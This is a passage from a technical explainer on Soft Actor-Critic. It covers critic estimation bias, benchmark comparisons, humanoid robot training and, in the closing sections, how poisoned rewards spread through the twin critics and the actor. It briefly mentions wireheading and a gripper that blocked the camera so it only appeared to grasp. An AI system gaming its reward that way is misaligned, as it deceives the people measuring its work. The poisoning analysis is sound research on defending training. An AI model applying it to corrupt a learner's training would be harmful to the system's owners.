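This is negative when σ exceeds about 1.8ε if the errors are independent, or 5.6ε if their correlation is 0.9. Saglam and colleagues argue that σ grows as the agent explores and receives a wider range of rewards, so underestimation should get worse during training.

Bootstrapping passes underestimates back to earlier states, just as it does overestimates. With ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, each minimum is too low by about 0.08. If this happened at every step, the values would settle about 7.8 too low at γ = 0.99. A single critic's values would settle 9.9 too high with the same ε, so in this example taking the minimum mostly replaces an overestimate with an underestimate.

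To measure the bias, Saglam and colleagues trained TD3 for a million steps on tasks from the physics simulators Box2D and MuJoCo (used for Ant, Hopper and Humanoid). They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. On Ant, where the true values kept rising, the gap kept widening. On Humanoid, Swimmer and a two-legged walker, the gap levelled off once the true values did. SAC's bias may differ in size because its actor is random and its targets include entropy.

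### Less exploration where the critics are unsure

Taking the minimum can discourage exploration because the critics' estimates tend to differ more for actions that the robot leg has rarely tried. Suppose both critics estimate the value of a familiar torque at 10, while their estimates for an unfamiliar one are 12 and 9. The unfamiliar torque has the higher average, 10.5, but the lower minimum. At α = 0.2, a Boltzmann policy that used the average would choose the unfamiliar torque about 12 times as often as the familiar one. If it used the minimum, it would choose the familiar torque about 150 times as often as the unfamiliar one, and the replay buffer would gain few transitions that could show which estimate was more accurate.

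Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning*, tested this on a task with only one decision that matters. A negative action ends the episode with no reward. Any other action leads to a second state, where the next step earns a random reward within 5 of a set mean. When the mean was +1, entering the second state was the right choice, and the version that used the minimum struggled to learn it. When the mean was −1 and entering was a mistake, a version that used the maximum of the two critics struggled most. Each result is an average over 60 random seeds. The experiment replaced the actor with a simple search over sampled actions, so a badly trained actor cannot explain the difference.

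They then compared four rules for computing TD3's targets on standard control tasks, with ten seeds each. On Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the minimum gave the highest returns and the maximum the lowest. Averaging the critics or picking one at random for each episode gave returns in between. On Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, and Swimmer, a jointed body that moves through fluid, the maximum did best and the minimum worst.

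The four robots that did best with the minimum can all end an episode early by falling or losing their posture, while Reacher, Swimmer and HalfCheetah cannot. HalfCheetah also did no better with the minimum in the TD3 paper's ablation. Taking the minimum may therefore help mainly where a bad action can end the episode, but none of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

Underestimation can also hurt SAC itself. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the actor's hidden layers from 256 units to as few as 8 and left the critics unchanged. They used tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, another set of simulated robots. With smaller actors, returns fell, the critics' values dropped and the policies became less random. A full-sized actor trained on a small actor's data also did poorly, so limited capacity was only part of the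 problem. Replacing the minimum with the average or the maximum recovered much of the lost return. On a hopping task, some small actors then beat the full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in a version of SAC for discrete actions. On two Atari games, SAC with two critics underestimated values, while SAC with one critic overestimated them but scored much better. The experiments used only three seeds, but they show that a more cautious estimate does not always produce a better policy.

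### What the two critics share

Some methods for reducing underestimation assume that the two critics' errors are independent and average zero. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to both assumptions. If each critic's errors averaged zero, there would be no overestimation to correct. The errors cannot be independent, because the critics share their transitions, rewards and target.

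To see what this means for SAC, split each critic's error into a shared part c and an individual part, d₁ or d₂. Then

min(c + d₁, c + d₂) = c + min(d₁, d₂)

|(c + d₁) − (c + d₂)| = |d₁ − d₂|

Taking the minimum doesn't change the shared part of the critics' errors, c, which also cancels out when one critic's estimate is subtracted from the other's. Suppose c has a standard deviation of 3, each critic's individual part has a standard deviation of 1, and all three are independent. The correlation between the critics' errors is then 0.9. The minimum lowers the estimate by 0.56 on average, but the shared error is often 3 or more in either direction.

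Shared errors can come from several sources:

- **Rewards.** If a faulty sensor adds 0.1 to every recorded reward, both critics learn values that are 10 too high at γ = 0.99, and their disagreement need not change at all.
- **Luck.** If the buffer contains only one attempt at a risky torque, and the leg happened to stay upright, both critics fit that one result.
- **Bootstrapping.** An error in the shared target enters both critics.

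*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes a method for discrete actions in which varying the fraction of data that two value functions share moves their bias smoothly from negative to positive.

### What critic disagreement measures

SAC's critics differ mainly in their initial weights, so they tend to disagree most where the replay buffer holds little data. Their disagreement is therefore a rough sign of uncertainty from limited data.

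Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, describe a family of rules that use this signal:

Q = mean − β × standard deviation

For two critics, the standard deviation is half of their disagreement. Setting β = 1 gives the minimum, β = 0 gives the average and β = −1 gives the maximum. The sign of β therefore determines whether disagreement discourages or encourages an action. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, a SAC-based algorithm with a second actor just for exploration. That actor learns from the average plus a bonus for disagreement, which makes it more likely to try actions that the critics disagree about.

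Two critics are a very small sample, though. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their estimates are still within 0.2 of each other about 11% of the time. High disagreement also does not always mean the agent needs more data. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports severe disagreement between SAC's critics when an adversary disturbs the agent during training. Its method penalizes excessive disagreement but keeps the minimum in the target.

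Low disagreement between the critics is harder to interpret. Both may be right, or both may have learned the same error, and the two estimates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Other ways to combine critics

#### Averaging

Replacing the minimum with the average removes the deliberate downward shift. It also reduces noise, but only slightly when the critics' errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the error falls by 5%. Any overestimation that both critics share remains.

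Whether it is safe to average the critics instead of taking their minimum depends heavily on the networks. BRO averages its critics, and its designers tested it with different networks on simulated dogs with 38 action dimensions. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 they can contribute at most 100 to a value. With ordinary networks, the critics' values averaged about 120,000 and the final return was 167. With BRO's more stable networks, the values averaged 58 and the return was 763.5.

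Some methods, such as WD3, use a weighted combination of the minimum and the average, so the user has to choose the weight. With equal weights, estimates of 10.0 and 9.4 give 9.55. WD3 is one of the methods that Saglam and colleagues criticised.

#### Distributional critics and TQC

A distributional critic predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average, but this doesn't correct overestimation by itself. *ADDQ* found that when SAC used distributional critics on MuJoCo tasks, taking the minimum of two critics worked far better than using one critic or the standard double estimator.

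Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC) makes a finer correction than taking the minimum (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020, *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*). In the main version, five critics each predict 25 possible returns for the next state and action. The algorithm pools all 125, discards the highest few and builds the target from the rest. The number discarded is set per critic, so a setting of two removes the ten highest values from the pool. The actor learns from the average of all 125, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets.

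TQC discards the highest predicted returns, which lowers an action's estimated value more when its possible returns are widely spread. It therefore penalizes actions with unpredictable results, even when the critics agree about them.

On Humanoid, TQC averaged 9,540 over ten runs, compared with 7,760 for SAC, but it took about 37 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 11 for SAC. On HalfCheetah, TQC did best without truncation, which makes it a distributional SAC with five larger critics and no correction for overestimation. That version averaged 18,090, compared with 12,410 for standard SAC. Truncation cannot explain this improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of distributional critics, larger networks and more critics.

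Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested whether tuning SAC's minimum could match TQC. They varied the number of critics under the minimum, with both normal and larger networks, and found no improvement on SAC's published results. Changing the number of critics gives only coarse control, because with independent errors the expected shift jumps from −0.56σ for two critics to −0.85σ for three.

They also found that the critics' disagreement varies across states and actions. In a version with two critics, about 65% of the discarded returns for a given state and action came from one critic and 35% from the other, but over the whole buffer each contributed about half. Neither critic consistently gave the higher estimates, so permanently removing one would not have solved the problem.

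*Stochastic Actor-Critic* lowers the target by an amount that depends on the target's estimated variance, so it can respond to randomness in the environment without relying on disagreement between critics.

#### Larger ensembles with a random subset

Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning (REDQ) trains many critics but takes the minimum over a random subset, usually of two. Suppose five critics estimate 9.4, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.6. Their average is 9.94 and their minimum is 9.4, while the minimum of a random pair is 9.68 on average. A larger ensemble therefore does not have to make the target more pessimistic.

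According to Turcato and colleagues, REDQ uses ten critics and updates each one 20 times per environment step. This is 200 critic updates per step, compared with two in standard SAC. The extra updates let REDQ learn more from each transition, so any comparison with SAC has to separate the effect of the updates from the effect of the ensemble.

*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) isolates the effect of the ensemble more closely. It compares two versions of an algorithm that plans with a learned model, one with two critics and one that samples two critics from five. Both versions worked fairly well, and the larger ensemble did slightly better on the harder dog-running and humanoid-walking tasks.

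### Do regularised critics still need the minimum?

The case for taking the minimum has weakened for critics with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard mean and spread. Layer normalisation is a form of regularisation, which keeps a network's estimates from becoming extreme or fitting the training data too closely.

In their study of overestimation and overfitting, Nauman and colleagues tested 64 SAC designs on 14 tasks, with ten seeds per design. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than taking the minimum did. Once a design included network regularisation or periodic resets of the networks, adding the minimum or a tunable variant of it often made performance worse. The minimum helped in DeepMind Control's walking and running tasks but significantly hurt performance in MetaWorld, where a robot arm manipulates objects. Layer normalisation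 also performed very poorly on MetaWorld.

BRO goes further and, by default, averages its critics instead of taking their minimum. The critics have about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as standard SAC models, and combine layer normalisation with weight decay and periodic resets. In BRO's experiments, averaging improved performance without increasing overestimation. Restoring the minimum was one of the three most harmful changes tested, along with shrinking the critics and making fewer updates. The gains from averaging and optimistic exploration were largest for smaller networks, which suggests that regularisation matters more than size in making the minimum unnecessary.

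Two projects on humanoid robots, with the same two lead authors, support this explanation. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a version of TD3 without layer normalisation and found that the minimum generally did better than the average. They had tried layer normalisation and other features of large critic designs such as BRO and SimBa, but these slowed training without a significant benefit. They recommended choosing between the minimum and the average separately for each task.

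Later that year, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, added layer normalisation because it stabilised training on robots with many joints. In this setup, averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the minimum for both TD3 and their SAC variant, FastSAC, so they dropped the minimum from FastSAC, which also uses distributional critics. FastSAC learned to control a full humanoid in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the team ran its policies on a real robot. Several other settings changed between the two projects, so layer normalisation is a likely but unproven reason for the reversal.

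Even recent algorithms with distributional critics may need some control over high estimates. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses TQC's truncation and reports substantially worse performance without it. *FastDSAC*, which, like FastSAC, was designed for humanoids, keeps the minimum in both the critics' target and the actor's loss. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches SAC with the minimum. Standard SAC has small critics without normalisation, so the good results from averaging in BRO and FastSAC do not show that averaging would be safe in standard SAC.

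## How well Soft Actor-Critic performs

In 2018, SAC matched the best available algorithms on easy simulated robot tasks and beat them on hard ones. The original version now performs far worse than newer methods on the hardest benchmarks. However, several of those methods are modified versions of SAC, and some of them can train a humanoid robot to walk in less than an hour.

### The 2018 benchmarks

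The December 2018 paper compared SAC with DDPG, PPO, TD3 and soft Q-learning. Most of the tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems that includes Ant and a humanoid. The 21-joint Humanoid, which was exceptionally difficult for off-policy algorithms, came from another collection, rllab. Haarnoja and colleagues trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and ran one test episode every 1,000 steps. They reported the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

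SAC did about as well as the other algorithms on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, it learned faster and reached much higher returns. DDPG made no progress on Ant or either humanoid task. PPO learned considerably more slowly than SAC, which Haarnoja and colleagues attribute to the large batches PPO needs on complex tasks. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with lower final returns. SAC also did well on all the tasks when it tuned its temperature α automatically.

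The test procedure may have exaggerated SAC's lead over soft Q-learning. During test episodes, SAC took its mean action, while soft Q-learning kept its exploration noise. In the first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues found on Ant that taking the mean action generally raised SAC's return. DDPG and PPO also ran without noise, so the difference in noise doesn't affect SAC's comparison with them. Five runs are enough to show that DDPG failed on the hard tasks, but not to rank algorithms that scored about the same on the easy ones.

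### Learning on real robots

An untrained robot falls often, and too many falls will damage it, so an algorithm trained on real hardware has to learn from little data. Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC on the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, without simulation or pretraining. The policy set the swing angle and extension of each leg. The reward favoured fast forward movement, measured by motion capture, and penalised jerky rotation, pitching too far and extending the front legs under the body. Because of hardware delays, one sensor reading did not fully describe the robot's state, so the networks also received the previous five observations and actions.

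The Minitaur learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about 400 episodes, which took roughly two hours. People stepped in only to reset the robot when it fell or drifted too far. It trained on flat ground but could also walk up and down a slope, push through an obstacle made of wooden blocks and step down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximisation for this robustness, but they did not train a policy without it on the same robot, so the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

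They also trained a robotic hand with three fingers and nine joints to turn a valve, shaped like the handle of a tap, until its coloured part pointed to the right. The valve started each episode at a random angle, which the policy had to work out from camera images. A motor reset the valve and measured its position for the reward, but the policy did not receive this measurement. Learning took 300,000 steps, or 20 hours including resets and network updates.

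Soft Actor-Critic learned the task in 3 hours when the policy received the valve's position directly. An earlier project had reported 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task. Differences between the two projects' setups may account for part of the gap.

### Why the TD3 paper scored SAC so low

The TD3 paper, also from 2018, ranks the algorithms very differently. It reports these returns from ten runs of a million steps each. They are the highest averages reached during training, so TD3's scores are slightly above the end-of-training figures from the paper's ablations.

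| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,637 | 3,564 | 4,683 | 4,372 |
| SAC | 2,347 | 2,997 | 1,284 | 655 |
| PPO | 1,795 | 2,165 | 3,318 | 1,083 |
| DDPG, OpenAI's code | 3,306 | 2,020 | 1,844 | 1,005 |
| DDPG, retuned | 8,577 | 1,860 | 3,098 | 889 |

On HalfCheetah, TD3 scored about four times as high as SAC. On Ant, SAC did worse than both versions of DDPG, although DDPG made no progress on that task in the SAC paper.

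The TD3 paper's supplement explains most of this conflict. The TD3 experiments used SAC's original code from January 2018, which had only one critic. They also used one gradient step per environment step, instead of the four SAC's designers had used, and trained for fewer steps in total. The single gradient step was meant to make the comparison fair, since TD3 also updates its critics once per step. According to the supplement, the newer version of SAC, with two critics, was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

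The reward scale may also have contributed. The TD3 team followed the January settings, which multiplied rewards by 3 on Walker2d and Ant and left them unchanged elsewhere. The August revision multiplied rewards by at least 5. The January code's effective temperature on HalfCheetah was therefore at least five times as high as the revision's, so its training favored random actions much more strongly.

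No experiment changed these settings one at a time, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. The two rows for DDPG suggest that such effects can be large. A different network and different settings raised DDPG's return on HalfCheetah by more than 5,000, over twice SAC's score, while slightly lowering its returns on Hopper and Ant. SAC's score of 2,347 is a fair measurement of the January code with a quarter of its usual updates, but a poor guide to SAC as people now use it.

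Both teams also ranked their own algorithm first. In the later comparison by Zhan and colleagues, neither algorithm won on every task.

### The original algorithm on current benchmarks

The 2018 design scores well below newer algorithms on harder tasks. *WIMLE* (2026) compares algorithms after a million steps on the dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. On a scale from 0 to 1, standard SAC scored 0.069. SimbaV2, which limits the size of its networks' weights and internal signals, scored 0.808, and BRO, the SAC-based algorithm with large regularised critics, scored 0.864. The paper's own method, also called WIMLE, scored 0.897. The gap was smaller on MyoSuite, a set of tasks with simulated muscles, where SAC scored 0.714 and SimbaV2 scored 0.990.

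WIMLE learns using SAC with distributional critics. It adds a learned model of the environment, which generates extra transitions, and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. BRO and WIMLE both build on SAC, so maximising entropy cannot be what keeps standard SAC from learning these tasks. Its small, unnormalised critics are a likelier cause, since value estimates exploded on the dog tasks when BRO's designers used ordinary networks.

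*FlashSAC* supports the same conclusion. Its algorithm, a larger and more heavily normalised SAC, outperformed SimbaV2 and several other recent methods across 40 tasks in which a single simulated robot supplied the data. PPO did particularly badly because it couldn't reuse the limited data.

### Training humanoid robots in parallel simulation

A graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. When data is this easy to generate, PPO loses little by discarding it, and PPO became the standard algorithm for training robots in simulation before running them in the real world. Seo and colleagues note that PPO is often the only algorithm that widely used robot-learning software supports.

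This advantage shrinks for robots with many joints, because their simulations run more slowly and data from the current policy covers only a small part of what the robot could do. In *FlashSAC*'s experiment with a simulated hand turning a cube, a million stored transitions from training covered a much broader range of positions and actions than a million new ones from the final policy.

FlashSAC runs 1,024 simulations in parallel and makes two updates, each on a batch of 2,048 transitions, for every 1,024 new transitions. It therefore uses each transition about four times on average, compared with 256 times under SAC's published settings. Its larger networks, with about 2.5 million parameters, let it learn more from each update.

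*FlashSAC* reports results on 25 tasks in these fast simulators. On 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, FlashSAC did about as well as PPO or slightly better. On ten tasks with humanoids and dexterous hands, it did far better, although it trained for only 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million. FlashSAC also used nearly the same settings for every task, while the other algorithms had task-specific ones.

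The team then used FlashSAC and PPO to train policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints, with the same rewards for both algorithms. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training before the real robot could walk stably on flat ground, and PPO needed about three hours. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC needed about four hours and PPO nearly 20.

FastSAC, the variant that learned to control a humanoid in 15 minutes, also learned faster than PPO. Seo and colleagues found that PPO struggled when simulated pushes hit the robot every one to three seconds, while FastSAC learned quickly. FastSAC also taught a real G1 robot a dance lasting more than two minutes, which it learned faster than FastTD3, the matching version of TD3. The team suspects that entropy helped it explore. An earlier version of FastSAC was unstable until the team changed its critics and retuned its exploration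 and optimisation settings, so SAC's results still depend heavily on such choices.

*FastDSAC* reports a G1 robot that walked backwards under joystick control and carried out a sequence of squatting, carrying and walking. The paper cautions that the result reflects both its algorithm and a mature training pipeline that varies the simulated physics. The same caution applies to the other robot demonstrations, but comparisons that keep the pipeline fixed, such as FlashSAC's with PPO, provide some evidence about the algorithm.

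The newest of these variants, *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026), modifies FlashSAC to sample recent transitions more often than old ones. For parallel simulation, it also removes the second critic and the normalisation of the networks' weights. Average scores over the whole of training rose by 23.1% across 14 parallel-simulation tasks. On a task where the G1 has to move a box, the success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.4%. When a single robot supplied the data, *WarpSAC* kept both critics and the normalisation, and the gain across nine tasks was only 4.5%.

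Even with plentiful data, dropping the second critic can make results less consistent. Wu and colleagues found this on a task where the G1 walks over rough ground.

They also trained a walking policy for the real G1 in 35 minutes, compared with 55 for FlashSAC. The FlashSAC team reported 20 minutes for its own method, but the two teams used different graphics cards and training setups. Times from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking these variants.

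### Where PPO is still preferred

Zhang and colleagues list the amount of computation, sensitivity to settings and ease of customisation as the usual reasons for choosing PPO over SAC. PPO also did better in their own experiments on precise control, such as flying the quadrotor. The newer variants' successes have mostly been in walking and handling objects, so they don't show which algorithm is better for precise control.

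PPO also remains a strong choice for four-legged robots. *Bridging the Gap* compared PPO with a repaired version of SAC on seven legged robots walking over rough ground. Both algorithms used 8,192 parallel simulations and reward functions that engineers had designed for PPO. SAC reached about the same returns as PPO on the five four-legged robots and higher returns on the two humanoids. But SAC took more computing time, and its results varied more between random seeds. On the G1 humanoid, a high return did not always mean the robot moved naturally.

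SAC took longer for several reasons. It needed larger networks and a learning rate about a tenth of PPO's, and it has to update the critics, the actor and the temperature separately. It also made many more updates for the same amount of data. It trained on 200 batches of 8,192 transitions for every 196,608 new ones, so it used each transition about eight times, twice as often as FlashSAC. This may be one reason FlashSAC beat PPO on training time and the repaired SAC did not, but the two projects also used different networks and hardware.

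Data reuse matters more on a real robot than in simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can run at once. *Bridging the Gap* proposes training a policy with SAC in simulation and then continuing on the real robot with the same algorithm, but does not test this.

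## What a manipulated reward does inside the algorithm

SAC doesn't check whether a reward is true. It uses whatever value r is stored in the replay buffer to compute the target for both critics. **Reward poisoning** means deliberately altering that value during training. The robot leg applies a real torque and reaches a real next state, but an attacker replaces r with r + δ before the algorithm learns from it.

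Rewards can also be wrong without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats badly specified rewards, sensor errors and wireheading (an agent hijacking its own reward channel) as forms of one problem. A faulty distance sensor can produce the same wrong reward as an attacker, and SAC would then make the same updates. But sensors usually fail for reasons unrelated to learning, while an attacker can choose the states and actions where a false reward does the most damage.

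A badly specified reward is a design mistake in which the sensor works but measures the wrong thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Wireheading and reward poisoning both involve interference with the measurement, by the agent in the first case and by an outsider in the second.

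*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, actions, rewards and policies. Many attacks on observations happen after training, when changing a few pixels can make a trained policy choose a bad action. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that such attacks leave the policy unchanged. A poisoned reward changes the policy, so the damage can continue after the attack ends.

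### What the attacker knows and can spend

A **white-box** attacker can see how the agent learns. The one Zhang and colleagues study knows the rules of the task and the learning algorithm, and sees the agent's whole table of values at every step. A **black-box** attacker knows much less. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes one that sees each state, action and reward, but doesn't know the algorithm or how the environment responds to actions, and lacks the memory to work these out from past steps. The attacker in *When Critics Disagree* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) falls in between. It sees both of SAC's critic estimates for the current state and action, but needs only the reward from the environment.

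A non-adaptive attacker follows a fixed rule, such as penalizing every torque above 2 newton-metres, while an adaptive attacker changes the rule as the agent learns. For Q-learning with a table, Zhang and colleagues prove that an adaptive attacker can impose a chosen policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while a non-adaptive one may need exponentially many. The fast attack requires larger changes to the rewards and works only if the attacker cares about few states.

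Goals differ too. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who want a particular policy, while the attacker in Xu and colleagues only wants the lowest possible return. Researchers usually limit the attacker in one or more of these ways:

- **Size per step.** No single reward may change by more than Δ.
- **Share of steps.** Xu and colleagues tested attacks on 0.5% to 20% of training steps. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, let each reward be false with a fixed probability below one half, but set no limit on its size.
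- **Size per episode.** In their experiments, Xu and colleagues also kept the total change in an episode below the difference between the best and worst possible returns.
- **Total size.** Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the changes over all of training. They count an attack as feasible only if this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

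A budget can also be soft, as in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), where the attacker may exceed it but is penalized for doing so.

### One false reward, two wrong critics

In the worked example of a critic update, the leg received a reward of 1 and the target was 10.54. If an attacker lowers the reward by 1.5, the amount Tashman and Cherkaoui subtracted in some of their attacks, the stored reward becomes −0.5. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the target falls to 9.04.

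Both critics train towards this target. Their current estimates are 10.2 and 9.9, so the true reward would have raised both, and the false one lowers both. If each critic were a table and closed a tenth of the gap to its target, the result would be:

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10.20 | 9.90 | 0.30 |
| After an update on the true reward | 10.23 | 9.96 | 0.27 |
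| After an update on the false reward | 10.08 | 9.81 | 0.27 |

Once both critics have fitted the target, the false reward makes each of them too low by 1.5, so they disagree by exactly as much as they would with the true reward. These errors are perfectly correlated, and at a correlation of 1 the formula for the expected minimum gives a correction of zero. Taking the minimum still removes some ordinary estimation noise, but none of the 1.5.

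This argument is exact only for tables. Two neural networks with different weights can respond differently to the same change in their target, so the disagreement may rise for a while, rise at neighbouring torques, or fall. Tashman and Cherkaoui measured the wireless data rate that the poisoned agent achieved, but not how far its critics disagreed afterwards, so their experiments don't show how the disagreement changes.

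Twin critics guard against errors that differ between the two networks, but both networks train on the same data, so they share any false rewards in it. Training them on separate data would help only against rewards that are too high. If a false reward raised one critic's estimate to 12.04 and left the other at 10.54, the minimum would be the unaffected estimate. If it instead lowered the first estimate to 9.04, the minimum would be the false value, which would then enter both critics' targets.

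### How long a false reward stays

Each time SAC draws a transition, it recomputes the next state's value but reuses the stored reward. SAC therefore replaces outdated value estimates as its networks improve, but keeps using the same false reward whenever it draws that transition.

When the algorithm samples one batch per environment step from a full buffer, it draws each transition about as many times as there are entries in a batch. With the settings Haarnoja and colleagues published, that is about 256 times over a million steps. Tashman and Cherkaoui used a buffer of 20,000 and batches of 16, so each transition is drawn about 16 times.

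False rewards stored early are sampled more often because the buffer holds fewer others at that point. In a run of a million steps, the standard buffer never drops anything, so a reward falsified at step 10,000 is sampled about 1,180 times by the end, and one falsified at step 500,000 about 180 times. If 1% of the stored rewards are false, about 92% of batches contain at least one. PPO discards a false reward with the rest of its batch after a few passes, though the effects may remain in its policy.

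The target in the example stays near 9.04 however often the transition is drawn, so the critics' estimates stop there and the penalty does not accumulate. If the buffer also holds nine true transitions from almost the same state and torque, the squared error pulls the critics towards the average of all ten rewards, which makes the estimate only 0.15 too low.

Maity and Mitra (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*. If each reward is false with probability ε, tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values for the average reward it receives, including the false ones. A small share of false rewards can therefore change which action the learner prefers if they are large enough. In their example, action L earns d, action R earns −d, and both lead to equally good futures. If d = 1 and an attacker replaces 1% of the rewards with −299 for L and +299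 for R, the average reward becomes −2 for L and +2 for R, so the learner prefers R.

The theorem doesn't cover SAC, because SAC uses neural networks and a finite replay buffer. But SAC's critics also minimise a squared error, which makes the average reward the natural target for them too.

### From the critics to earlier states and the actor

Bootstrapping passes the error back to the targets for earlier steps, even when the rewards at those steps are all true. The target networks delay the error but don't filter it out. If the policy would take the affected action, an error of 1.5 is still about 1.36 ten steps back and 0.55 a hundred steps back at γ = 0.99.

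The actor affects how far the error spreads, because SAC samples the next action in each target from the current policy. After a falsely low reward, the actor moves away from the affected torque, so the low estimate enters fewer targets. The leg also applies that torque less often, so the buffer gains few true rewards that could correct the estimate. After a falsely high reward, the actor moves towards the torque and the error enters more targets, but the leg then collects true rewards for it unless the attacker falsifies those too. An attacker who raises rewards therefore has to keep falsifying them, while one who lowers them can rely on the actor to keep correcting data out of the buffer. This reasoning follows from SAC's update rules, but the effects are less clear-cut in real networks, where changing one estimate also changes nearby ones.

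The actor's loss contains no reward, so a false reward reaches the actor only through the slope of the critics' estimates. In the earlier example, the lower critic's estimate rose by 2 for each unit of the scaled torque a, which pushed the actor towards more torque. Suppose false rewards lower the estimate by 1.5 at a = 0.6 but leave it unchanged at a = 0.4. The average slope between those points falls from 2 to −5.5, so the actor now reduces the torque. If the estimate had fallen by 1.5 for every torque in that state, the slope would have stayed at 2 and the actor's update would not have changed.

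### Changes that shift every value equally

Now suppose the attacker lowers every reward by the same amount c, in a task that never ends. Every value falls by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c/(1 − γ)

Subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers every value by c/(1 − γ). In the Bellman equation, the target changes by −c from the reward and by −γc/(1 − γ) from the next value, which add up to −c/(1 − γ). For c = 1.5 and γ = 0.99, every value falls by 150. The ranking of the actions is unchanged, and so is the Boltzmann policy, because the factor exp(−150/α) appears in every action's weight and cancels when the weights are normalized. The shift therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whether or not the objective includes entropy.

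The constant still makes learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains that a critic has to learn the same large offset separately for each state, and that errors in the offset can hide the small differences that matter for choosing actions. Its simplest example has three states and an average reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A 1% error in one of them is about as large as the smallest difference between them.

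In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained SAC on 15 simulated robot tasks with 100 added to every reward. They ran each task ten times for 3 million steps and subtracted the 100 before scoring. SAC did worse on 14 of the 15 tasks. It lost 55% of its advantage over a random policy on HalfCheetah and 85% on Ant, and it ended up worse than random on Humanoid. Subtracting 100 from every reward during training had similar effects. The offset caused the damage, since the damage disappeared when the algorithms learned to subtract an estimate of the average reward.

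An offset of 100 is far larger than the usual rewards in these tasks. SAC averaged between about 4 and 13 per step in the five tasks with predefined resets. The offset shifts values by 10,000, while an attacker who subtracts 1.5 shifts them by 150. The experiment shows that SAC can fail to find the best policy even when the offset leaves that policy unchanged, but it doesn't measure the harm from a small shift.

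Shifting the rewards also changes exploration. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to the rewards is equivalent to starting the critic with lower estimates. Untried actions then look worse than familiar ones, and learning becomes more conservative. By the same reasoning, subtracting a constant makes untried actions look better until the critic's estimates adjust to the new rewards.

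#### Random timing

An attacker who alters rewards at random, regardless of state and action, shifts the expected reward by the same amount everywhere. Subtracting 1.5 from a random 1% of rewards lowers the average reward by 0.015 and, at γ = 0.99, lowers values by 1.5. The attack also adds noise, since some transitions carry the whole penalty and most carry none. This noise can mislead the critics about states with little data, and taking the minimum of the two critics doesn't remove it because both train on the same false rewards. With more data, the noise averages out and only the constant shift remains.

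Xu and colleagues compared a randomly timed attack with two attacks whose penalties depended on the agent's actions, testing them on several algorithms, including SAC. The randomly timed attack was usually the least effective and often left the policy about as good as it was without an attack.

False rewards must therefore depend on the state or the action to change the best policy in a task without termination, but even that is not always enough. If the attacker adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state, every Q-value in state s changes by −Φ(s), whatever the action, so the preferences between torques stay the same. Researchers use this kind of change, called potential-based reward shaping, to speed up learning without altering the optimal policy.

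### When an episode can end

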